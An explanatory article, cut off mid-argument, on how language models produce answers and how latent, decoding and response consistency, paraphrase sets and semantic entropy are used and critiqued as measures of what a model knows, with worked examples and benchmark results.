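# Latent, decoding and response consistency as measures of what a language model knows

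## How a language model arrives at an answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A selection rule picks one piece, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Developers train these models on very large collections of text. Training leaves traces of facts in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, so a trained model can answer many factual questions without looking anything up.

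One way to find out which facts a language model knows is to check whether it agrees with itself. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of agreement in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*. Response consistency is agreement among the finished answers when a tester asks the same question several times or in several wordings. Decoding consistency is agreement among the choices that different selection rules make from the same probabilities. Latent consistency is agreement among the answers that different parts of the network favour before the model produces any words. All three concern parts of the same computation, which the question "Which sport did Michael Jordan play?" can illustrate.

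### From the question to token probabilities

The program first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, which also encodes the token's position in the text. The network then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

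Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and a feed-forward block. Both take in the hidden state and add something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write the step as a plain sum:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. A late hidden state is therefore the embedding plus everything that the components have added on the way.

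Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For the current token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for each token up to that point. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a close match between query and key gives the earlier token a high score, so that the head copies over more of that token's information. A layer has many heads working in parallel with different weights, so they can carry different information and favour different answers. The feed-forward block processes each token's hidden state separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) associates these blocks with transforming information and retrieving facts.

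*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) illustrates such a retrieval in simplified form with the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries "Michael" to the token "Jordan". Feed-forward blocks there combine the two names into a representation of the person, and their weights link that representation to associated facts, including that he plays basketball and belonged to the Chicago Bulls. Another attention head carries this information to "plays", the last token, where the model makes its prediction. In the question about Jordan's sport, the fact has to reach a different last token by the same kind of route. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates the retrieval in different components for different model families.

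The link from Jordan to basketball is always in the weights, even while the model is translating a recipe, but it becomes active in the hidden states only when a suitable input triggers it. So a fact can be present in the weights and absent from everything the model computes in reply to a particular question. Beckmann also points out that this mechanism retrieves whatever association the model learned in training, and that such associations can be wrong. The layers would process a false belief about Jordan (if "belief" is the right word) in the same way as a true one.

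After the last layer the model needs only the hidden state of the last token. It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one row for every token in the vocabulary, and obtains a score for each token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into token probabilities, which add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three tokens are in the running, with logits of 4 for "basketball", 2 for "baseball" and 1 for "golf". The softmax gives them 84%, 11% and 4%. Up to this point chance has played no part: the same weights and the same input yield the same probabilities, give or take rounding differences between machines.

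### From probabilities to text

A decoding strategy is the rule that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it returns "basketball" every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "baseball", at 11%, comes up about once in nine draws.

Most sampling also involves a temperature, a number T by which the program divides the logits before the softmax:

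p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

With T = 0.5, the probability of "basketball" in the example rises to 98%. With T = 2, it falls to 63%, and "baseball" climbs to 23%. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Another common setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, p = 0.9 and T = 1 would keep "basketball" and "baseball" and drop "golf". None of these settings changes what the model has stored, so one tester could see "basketball" in 98 answers out of 100 and another in 63, even with the same model and the same logits.

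The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question together with all the tokens before it. Early choices therefore bear on later ones. If the reply opens with "Michael Jordan played", the sport comes only after those words, and its probabilities depend on them too. If a draw lands on "baseball", the model carries on from there, and it may well produce a true sentence, since Jordan did spend the 1994 season in minor-league baseball. (Anyone who writes test questions has to settle beforehand whether that counts as correct.)

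A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps add little to a question about Jordan's sport, but a model may do much of a long calculation in them. They also complicate measurement, because the answer now follows hundreds or thousands of tokens that can differ from one run to the next. Liang and colleagues suggest in their 2024 survey that even a short preamble may do harm, because the network already leans towards an answer when it produces its first token, and polite opening words can disturb that leaning. This is only a hypothesis about the mechanism, which they offer to explain a small experiment.

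The model's final output is text, and two texts can differ in every token and still mean the same thing. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer. Comparing finished answers therefore always requires some judgement of meaning in addition to the model's own computation. One chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, August 2026 draft) covers transformers, pretraining and decoding.

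### Where an answer can be read, and with what access

A tester can read a language model's answer at three points: inside the model's layers, when the model chooses a token, and in the finished text.

Reading a model's hidden states requires access to its weights, which in practice means running a copy of the model or working with its developer. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so the tester also needs a way to turn it into an answer. One way is to apply the unembedding step at an intermediate layer (the logit lens). Another is to train a probe, a small classifier (often a logistic regression) that uses hidden states to predict a property such as whether an answer is correct.

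Measuring what a model knows at the point where it chooses a token requires access to the token probabilities. Developers who offer these through an API, the interface other programs use to query a model, usually return them as logarithms, or log-probabilities. Measuring what the model knows from its finished text requires only the ability to ask it questions.

The 2024 survey by Liang and colleagues labels the three levels of access white-box, grey-box and black-box, in that order, but other papers define these terms differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access includes both log-probabilities and a limited view of the hidden states. *DECK* (2026), a taxonomy of false model outputs, classifies methods that need only log-probabilities as white-box. It is safer to ask whether a method needs weights, token probabilities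 or text alone than to rely on the labels.

Which of the three points a researcher can read often depends on the model. Anyone can read all three in an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Closed models vary, and some newer ones expose less than their predecessors did. *DECK* obtained log-probabilities from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash through their APIs, but the API for Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered none. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, users cannot get log-probabilities or set temperature or top-p when the model reasons before answering. Users cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set a temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, and users cannot turn reasoning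 off in Claude Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 omits the text of its reasoning from the reply unless the user requests a summary.

An outsider who studies one of these restricted models sees little beyond the finished text. The usual workaround is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and treating the frequencies of the answers as estimates of their probabilities. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions this method for closed models and notes that it is less efficient than reading probabilities in a single pass. In the example above, estimating the 11% for "baseball" with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 250 runs, while a log-probability would have given the figure at once. The frequencies also measure something slightly different, because they reflect a temperature that the tester did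 not choose and, if the model reasons first, they average over many different chains of thought.

The 2026 paper by Liang and colleagues shows that each point on the path to an answer determines the next, but not the previous one. The last hidden state determines the token probabilities, but many different hidden states lead to the same probabilities. One reason is that the network rescales the vector before the unembedding, so doubling its length changes nothing. Similarly, the token probabilities determine how often each text will appear, but a single text shows only which tokens were chosen. Something about the answer could therefore, in principle, be readable in the layers but missing from the output, which is a theoretical reason to want the deeper access.

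A hidden state contains more information than a finished answer, but that information is harder to use. A probe needs examples labelled as correct or incorrect, and it has to separate the relevant signal from everything else in the hidden state. Comparing finished answers usually needs no training, only more runs and some way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

### What a single answer is worth

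If a tester asks a model once which sport Michael Jordan played and it answers "Basketball", that correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

A model that has a fact ought to give the same answer when the question is paraphrased, but it may not. In an example from the 2024 survey, a model is asked to count the full stops in a short string of dots and exclamation marks. Moving the string to a new line and changing a few words around it can change the model's count, although the string itself is the same. Testing a single wording therefore shows only how the model responds to that wording.

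Decoding adds chance to this. With the logits assumed earlier, a single draw gives something other than "basketball" about 16% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 37% at a temperature of 2. A model can therefore answer wrongly despite strongly favouring the right answer, or answer correctly while hardly favouring it. Repeating and rewording the question deals with both problems reasonably well, which is the usual reason for measuring consistency.

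Guessing is harder to rule out. A blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Repeating the question soon exposes a guess that changes from run to run, but some guesses are stable. A model that had learned only that Jordan was a tall American athlete could reasonably guess "basketball". It could give that answer for every wording of the question and at any moderate temperature, and its later layers could all favour the same token. A model that has learned a common misconception can also repeat it as consistently as a fact. Barez and colleagues make the general point that when a test examines only inputs and outputs, good results on a finite set of questions do not establish what mechanism produced them. Examining the model's internals helps only if the tester knows what the internal signal represents, and a probe that predicts correct answers may have picked up something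 merely correlated with them.

Agreement shows that the answer was not an accident of one phrasing or one sample. Whether it also shows that the model knows something, and not only that the model is consistent, depends on what else could have produced the agreement. The other possible explanations differ across the three measures, which look for agreement between finished answers, token choices and layers.

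## Defining latent, decoding and response consistency

### A common definition

Liang and colleagues define all three kinds of consistency in the same way in their 2024 survey. A tester collects several answers to one question from one stage of the model's computation, then scores how far they agree. The survey's word for a collected item, whether a text, a token or a latent state, is an expression. For a model M and a question x, each type of expression e has its own distribution O_e(M, x), and the tester draws a set of samples from it:

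Y = {y(1), y(2), …, y(n)}, with each y(i) drawn from O_e(M, x) and e ∈ {response, decoding, latent}

The same answer can appear in Y several times, and the more the set consists of repeats, the more consistent the model is. The survey works through two scores on {4, 3, 3, 3, 4}, five answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to one question. One score is the negative variance. The mean is 3.4, so each 4 lies 0.6 above it and each 3 lies 0.4 below:

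−D(Y) = −(2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 5 = −0.24

The other is the negative entropy, which ignores the size of the numbers and uses only their shares, here 60% and 40%:

−H(Y) = 0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ −0.971 bits

Because of the minus signs, a higher score means more agreement, and both scores reach zero when all the answers are the same. An even split between two answers would give −1 bit, so by this measure GPT-4o was split almost evenly between 3 and 4.

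The scores can disagree. Replacing both 4s with 400s would leave the entropy unchanged but multiply the variance by more than 150,000. Variance's sensitivity to the size of differences may be reasonable for estimates of a distance in kilometres, where a large error is worse than a small one, but it makes no sense for "basketball" and "baseball", which have no numerical distance between them. The survey calls both scores trivial and limits them to numerical labels, but entropy can be used more widely because it needs only a rule for when two answers count as the same.

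The definition also does not specify how to draw the samples. At the response level, the survey allows answers to vary through random sampling or small changes to the question, although the formula includes only one question x. A model can give consistent answers under one kind of variation and inconsistent answers under the other. A consistency score therefore means little without the question wordings, the temperature and the number of samples, and two scores are comparable only if the testers drew their samples in the same way.

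### Other uses of "internal consistency"

Liang and colleagues use "internal consistency" for all three kinds. Two months before their survey, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) had used the term more narrowly in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, for the share of intermediate layers whose decoded answer matches the final layer's. A clearer name for this is layer agreement. It is one way to measure latent consistency, but it describes a single run of the model, so a perfect score does not show that the model would give the same answer to a paraphrase, or even to the same question asked again.

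The phrase has a third meaning in psychological testing, where it traditionally means that different questionnaire items about one trait yield matching results. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of such tests on language models, uses it more loosely for answers that stay stable when the test changes. One experiment it covers used 2,500 configurations that varied the instructions, items, languages, answer labels and orderings. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, most of this would be response consistency.

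### The full-stop experiment

Liang and colleagues compared the three kinds of consistency by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, how many full stops are in the string `.!..!..!`. The string contains five full stops and three exclamation marks. The page *Experiment Details on Three Types of Consistency* in the survey's code repository lists the settings and the individual answers.

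For response consistency, they sampled five written replies using top-p at a fixed temperature. To make the replies more diverse, they also prompted the model to reason step by step. The answer was 5 in one reply and 3 in the other four.

For decoding consistency, they recorded which digit the model produced under five decoding strategies: greedy decoding, plain sampling, top-p sampling with p = 0.95, top-k sampling and beam search. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, here 50. Beam search keeps several partial texts as it generates, here five, and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Plain sampling produced a 3, and the other four produced a 4.

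The latent test started from the hypothesis that different attention heads lead to different answers. Liang and colleagues picked one layer and set the output of all but one of its heads to zero. They then ran the rest of the network as usual and noted the most probable output token. They did this for heads 0 and 16 in each of layers 0, 15 and 30. Both heads in layer 0 led to the answer 0. In layer 15, one led to 5 and the other to 4, and in layer 30 both led to 4.

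The survey gives the three sets of answers but does not score them. Its two formulas yield these values:

| Kind of consistency | What varied | Answers | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | The head left active | 0, 0, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 1.459 | 4.14 |
| Decoding | The decoding strategy | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 0.722 | 0.16 |
| Response | The random draw, with written reasoning | 5, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.722 | 0.64 |

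Liang and colleagues compare the pattern in these results to an hourglass. The answers vary widely in the lower layers, converge towards the top of the network, agree most at the decoding stage and spread out again in the finished replies. They suggest that answers from heads near the bottom may be more or less random because the computation has barely begun. Heads near the top can use everything that earlier layers have added to the hidden state, so their answers converge. Agreement stays high at the decoding stage because decoding strategies all tend towards the most probable token. They explain the spread in the finished replies with the hypothesis mentioned earlier, that a reply's opening words disturb the answer.

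### How well the evidence supports the hourglass

The hourglass widens at the bottom if spread is measured by variance, but not if it is measured by entropy. The decoding and response sets each contain four matching answers and one exception, so their entropy is identical. The response set has the higher variance because its exception, 5, is two away from the majority's 3, while the decoding set's exception, 3, is only one away from the majority's 4. The 5 was also the only correct reply. If it had been 4 or 2, the two variances would have been equal.

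With samples this small, even a real difference would be hard to detect. When four of five answers match, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate is 28% to 99%. Liang and colleagues also tested only one question on one model, and tried only six of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B.

The decoding set also has some agreement built in. When the answer is a single token, beam search makes the same choice as greedy decoding because there are no later tokens to consider, so two of the five picks always match. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 60%. If we ignore the small effect of the top-k and top-p limits, at least four of the five strategies will pick 4 in about 65% of trials, compared with about 34% for five independent draws from the same probabilities. A decoding set like this will therefore tend to look more consistent than five sampled replies, even if the model is equally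 uncertain in both cases.

The latent results have a simpler explanation than growing knowledge. Switching off heads in layer 0 changes the input to the 31 layers that follow, whereas switching them off in layer 30 affects only one later layer. With no heads switched off, greedy decoding gave the answer 4. That answer should survive more often when the heads switched off are near the top of the network than when they are near the bottom, whatever the individual heads contribute. The results also do not show random choice among the lower heads, since switching off either head in layer 0 led to the same answer. The two heads led to different answers only in the middle layer.

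The comparison between decoding and response mixes two changes, because only the written replies involved step-by-step reasoning. The biggest difference between these sets is the preferred answer, which moved from 4 to 3. Mistakes in the written reasoning may explain this shift, since two of the four replies that arrived at 3 counted one full stop after each exclamation mark. That error has little to do with polite opening words, which none of the five published replies contains. The reasoning in the reply that arrived at 5 was no better, as it began by finding a period "after the first dot".

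A fairer test would keep the prompt and the number of samples the same at each level and use several hundred questions with known answers. Nobody appears to have published one, but two other papers are relevant to parts of the hourglass. Xie and colleagues studied four models on true-or-false tasks and found that layer agreement was noisy in the early layers and rose in the middle and final ones. This supports the upper half of the hourglass better than the experiment with six heads does. They also found that step-by-step reasoning lowered layer agreement but made the answers more accurate, so written reasoning may well disrupt a model's initial judgement, but this isn't necessarily harmful.

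The other paper is *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), which reports an hourglass of a different kind. It covers eight open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (the weights described earlier). One of its measures, the participation ratio, describes how evenly a model's hidden states spread over the directions available to them:

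PR = (Σ λ(i))² / (K × Σ λ(i)²)

where λ(i) is the variance of the hidden states along direction i and K is the number of directions. The ratio is 1 if the variance is the same in every direction and 1/K if all of it lies along one. In all eight models, the ratio was at its lowest in the middle layers and rose again in the final ones. Only the Qwen models also had a high ratio in the early layers, which completes the hourglass. The Llama models, the family that Liang and colleagues used, started low.

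Despite the similar shape, this result does not replicate the hourglass of answers. Chakraborty and colleagues compared hidden states from many different texts, and those states can vary widely even when there is perfect agreement on each question. The narrow part is also in a different place, since Liang and colleagues put it at the choice of a token, after the last layer, whereas the participation ratio is already rising again in the final layers. The hourglass of answers is best treated as an untested hypothesis, and the three definitions do not depend on it.

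### Consistency, logic, calibration and accuracy

In logic, a set of statements is consistent if no two of them contradict each other. Liang and colleagues start from this definition, but their formula only compares answers to the same question, so it can miss contradictions between answers to different questions. A model might always say that the string `.!..!..!` has eight characters, that three are exclamation marks, that three are full stops and that there are no other characters. Each answer would get a perfect consistency score, even though they can't all be true. A model could also avoid contradicting itself within any single reply but change its statements from one reply to the next.

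Calibration concerns whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In the usual sense, a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Xie and colleagues use a weaker condition that involves only the order of the answers:

Score(i) ≤ Score(j) if and only if P(answer i is correct) ≤ P(answer j is correct)

A model could meet this condition by giving scores of 98% and 99% to answers that are right 50% and 60% of the time. The share of samples that agree can serve as such a score, but we can tell whether it is calibrated in either sense only by comparing the model's answers with known correct ones.

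In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions with more than one correct answer. Average consistency across contexts ranged from 67% to 82% and was higher for more capable models. The models sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated their own consistency. Even highly consistent models usually gave substantial probability to answers they did not choose. Finished answers can therefore agree while the token probabilities remain divided, which is a practical reason to measure response and decoding consistency separately.

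*DECK* bases its classification of wrong answers on this separation, using agreement among five samples and token probability as two independent scales. It labels an error "entrenched" if the model repeats it with high token probability and "knotted" if the model repeats it with low token probability. A knotted error could arise if, for example, the model divided its probability among many wordings of the same answer.

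None of these scores uses the correct answer, so none measures accuracy. In the full-stop experiment, most decoding strategies gave 4 and most written replies gave 3, and both are wrong. Liang and colleagues hypothesise that consistency comes close to correctness, but their definition doesn't require this.

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong, as a test with eye charts shows. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes how four models that accept images read the direction of the symbols on such charts. On some charts, all the symbols were identical. In their fast modes, the models reported the same direction for every symbol on 96% to 100% of these charts, but their accuracy differed sharply. Google's Gemini in fast mode was the least accurate combination of model and mode, yet it would have passed a check of consistency alone.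 The test measured agreement within single replies, which is easier to achieve than agreement among separate replies because a model can repeat the label it has just written.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) set a much stricter standard. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as that answer. To meet this standard even half the time, a model would need to give the same wrong answer with a probability of about 95% per draw. Nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, made such errors on a set of science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly, so errors that repeated sampling cannot expose made up a larger share of their mistakes.

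A model can also be accurate without being consistent. If it is asked to name a sport that Michael Jordan played professionally, half its replies could be "basketball" and half "baseball". Every reply would be correct, but the entropy of its replies would be one bit, the maximum for two answers.

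## Measuring response consistency with paraphrases and repeated samples

The two ways of testing response consistency, repeating a question and rewording it, isolate different sources of variation in a model's answers.

### Resampling and rewording

Repeated sampling keeps the prompt's wording fixed and uses a temperature above zero, so differences between the answers come from the random choice of tokens. Self-consistency voting (Wang and colleagues, 2023) samples several chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples extra replies and flags statements in the first reply that the others don't support, because invented details tend to vary between replies.

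Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so if a reworded question gets a different answer, the difference comes from the wording. An early example is ParaRel (Elazar and colleagues, 2021), which has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace. Each pattern has a blank for the answer, and language models of the time often filled it differently when only the pattern changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to full questions and free-form answers.

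Greedy decoding is not perfectly repeatable in practice. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, an October follow-up to that July paper, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran four model set-ups twice on the same school maths problems with identical settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the answers to paraphrases changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right between runs. A tester should not attribute a difference of that size between two wordings to the wording.

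The follow-up also compared resampling with rewording. Four models answered about 400 questions in seven wordings each, with five samples per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two samples of the same wording did. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on a benchmark where it answered about 1% of the questions correctly.

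The direction of this result is no surprise. Let p be the probability of a correct answer to one wording of a question, and p̄ its average over wordings. Then:

P(two samples of one wording disagree) = 2 × average of p(1 − p)

P(samples of two wordings disagree) = 2 × p̄(1 − p̄)

The second minus the first equals twice the variance of p across wordings. This cannot be negative, so only the size of the difference is informative. For Qwen3 8B it implies a variance of about 0.053, which means the model's chance of answering a question correctly had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points across wordings.

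Resampling alone therefore misses some of the variation in a model's answers. When Faghih and colleagues spread five attempts over five wordings instead of one, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by 1 to 10 percentage points, and the share with all five answers correct fell by up to 11. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade text, similarly found that rewording a grading prompt reduced agreement more than repeated runs did. It also found that when decoding is noisy, repeated runs of the same prompt already disagree, which can hide sensitivity to wording.

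*Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrasing and repeated sampling as baselines for other experiments. Some targeted changes to medical prompts altered a model's answers more than resampling did, but no more than ordinary paraphrasing did. Such effects may have little to do with the feature the experimenters meant to test.

### Building a paraphrase set

A paraphrase set is useful only if every wording asks for the same information. The July paper by Faghih and colleagues builds its sets in four steps:

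1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each benchmark question several times. Every request includes a cue about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or about style, such as a formal or casual tone.
2. A filter drops near copies. It divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and discards any paraphrase that scores 0.8 or more.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the two questions are interchangeable. A smaller model then scores whether the original entails the paraphrase and whether the paraphrase entails the original, and both scores have to pass a threshold of 0.75.
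4. Five people check a sample of about 1,250 pairs, deciding whether the two questions "ask the exact same thing".

For example, "Which sport did Michael Jordan compete in?" shares five of the six words in "Which sport did Michael Jordan play?", an overlap of 0.83, so the filter would drop it. "Michael Jordan was a player of what sport?" scores 0.5 and would go on to the third step. Entailment has to hold in both directions because a paraphrase that adds or loses a condition may still entail the original or follow from it.

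The human checks agreed with the automatic ones on 92.4% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Even a small error rate matters, because one faulty paraphrase is enough to make a whole set look inconsistent. Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, where a set had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If every disagreement there was a faulty paraphrase that had passed the filters, and if these were spread randomly across the sets, about half of the sets contained at least one.

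GPT-4.1-mini also judged its own paraphrases, so Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as a second judge. This stricter filtering raised agreement with people to about 97.7%, which by the same calculation leaves a faulty paraphrase in roughly one set in six. It also halved the share of questions on which GPT-4.1-mini's original answer differed in correctness from its majority answer, from 2.7% to 1.35%. For Llama-3 8B, the share fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain much of a strong model's apparent inconsistency but little of a weak model's.

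### Grading answers and grouping them by meaning

The next step is to label each answer. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues use three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Four language models grade each answer, and a label counts only if at least three of them assign it, including both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5. For maths, a program converts numbers to a standard form, so that 0.25 and 1/4 match.

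Labelling answers only as correct or incorrect puts all wrong answers in one category, which hides some of the disagreement. On MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, Llama-3 8B's answers to two wordings of the same problem differed in correctness 11% of the time but in value 45% of the time, because the model often gave different wrong answers.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares the answers themselves and uses two-way entailment to decide which of them mean the same. A program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with a member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other in the context of the question, the new answer joins that group. If it fits nowhere, it starts a new group. The program then computes the entropy over groups instead of texts:

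H = −Σ P(c) × log₂ P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, or simply their share of the samples if the tester has no token probabilities.

Suppose five samples are "Basketball", "Basketball", "He played basketball", "Basketball, for the Bulls" and "Baseball". Treating each distinct text as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. Grouping the answers by sport puts four in one group and one in another, which gives 0.72 bits. Strict two-way entailment gives 1.37 bits, because "Basketball, for the Bulls" entails "Basketball" but not the reverse, so it gets its own group. Extra detail can look like disagreement, so it is worth reading some of the groups before trusting the score.

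### The metrics on a small example

In this invented example, a model answers five questions in five wordings each, and a grader marks every answer as right (R) or wrong (W):

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R | R | R | R |
| 2 | R | W | W | R | W |
| 3 | W | R | R | R | W |
| 4 | W | W | W | W | W |
| 5 | R | R | R | W | R |

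The metrics in the July paper come out as follows:

| Metric | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Questions right in the original wording | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| Average accuracy | Right answers over all wordings | 14 of 25 = 56% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | Questions whose most common label is "right" | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| Any-wording accuracy | Questions right in at least one wording | 4 of 5 = 80% |
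| All-wordings accuracy | Questions right in every wording | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| Reliability gap | Any-wording minus all-wordings accuracy | 60 points |
| Mismatch rate | Questions whose original label differs from the majority label | 2 of 5 = 40% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | Originally right questions with a wrong majority | 1 of 3 = 33% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | Originally wrong questions with a right majority | 1 of 2 = 50% |
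| Conflict rate | Questions with at least two different labels | 3 of 5 = 60% |

Original and majority-vote accuracy are both 60%, although the model loses question 2 and gains question 3. The mismatch rate reveals this exchange.

As a tester adds wordings, any-wording accuracy can only rise and all-wordings accuracy can only fall, so neither is comparable between sets of different sizes. The October follow-up makes them comparable by estimating both for a fixed number of wordings, k. If a question has c correct answers among m wordings, the chance that k randomly chosen wordings are all correct is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k). For question 5 with k = 2, these chances are 60% and 100%.

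The choice between the two measures can determine which model scores higher. At k = 5, they ranked the models in opposite orders in about half of 118 pairs with nearly equal average accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy, but Llama-3 8B scored 10.0 points higher when all five answers had to be right and 9.3 points lower when only one did.

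### What rewording did to 13 models

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, none newer than 2025, on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500. Average accuracy over all wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points.

Results on individual questions changed much more. The mismatch rate was highest, at 23%, for Qwen3 0.6B on MATH-500 and Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. Qwen3 1.7B's majority-vote accuracy on TruthfulQA was the same as its original accuracy. The published percentages imply that it answered 65 of 385 questions correctly in the original wording, and that under the majority vote 22 of these were no longer correct and 22 others became correct. Another 45 switched between a wrong answer and no attempt. GPT-4.1 was more consistent, with mismatch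 rates from 3% on GSM8K to 14% on SimpleQA.

According to the paper, up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting labels. On the factual benchmarks, this figure includes sets in which the model never answered correctly. Qwen3 1.7B had conflicting labels on 47% of its SimpleQA sets but answered at least one wording correctly for only 2.4% of the questions, so nearly all of these conflicts were between a wrong answer and no attempt.

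The figure may also be too low. For Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, one table gives an overall conflict rate of 47.6%, but another gives 64% for questions the model first answered correctly and 66% for the rest. The overall rate would have to be between those two numbers.

All-wordings accuracy has a similar problem on the maths benchmarks, where the paper reports both 70.0% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. The figures for the factual benchmarks agree with each other. These are some of the results on TruthfulQA:

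| Model | Original | Any wording | All wordings | Reliability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 27.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% | 32.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.7% | 63.0% | 16.9% | 46.1 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% | 31.4 points |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning first | 81.8% | 87.6% | 69.8% | 17.8 points |

GPT-4.1 had the smallest gap of the 13 models and Qwen3 4B the largest. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap for Qwen3 32B. In the October follow-up, however, switching on reasoning in six Qwen3 models lowered their average accuracy on MMLU by 3.0 points and the share of questions they got right in every wording by 10.9 points.

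Ordinary paraphrases also understate how easily deliberately chosen rewordings can make a model answer incorrectly. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning but cause errors. GPT-5 got at least one of five such paraphrases wrong for 12% to 26% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Some of those errors would probably have appeared without rewording, because some of the first correct answers were lucky.

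A model that knows more than its answers to one wording reveal might do better if it paraphrases the question before answering. Faghih and colleagues asked seven models to write several paraphrases of each SimpleQA question and then give a single answer. Correct answers rose by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points in six of the models, but wrong answers rose in the same six, often by far more. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct and from 39.5% to 68.2% incorrect, mainly because it declined to answer less often. Faghih and colleagues present the gains as partial recovery of hidden knowledge, but a model that attempts more questions will get a few more right even if it recalls nothing new.

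### Does one correct wording show that the model knows?

Faghih and colleagues treat any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper limit on what a model knows. They argue that a free-form answer is very unlikely to be correct by chance. Even a model that knew only that the capital of France is a city would have thousands of cities to choose from, so one correct answer is strong evidence that it has learned the fact.

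This argument assumes that guesses spread evenly over all possible answers. A language model's guesses favour plausible ones, and many questions have few of those, such as a sport, a decade or a small whole number. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of six wordings, independently. Then:

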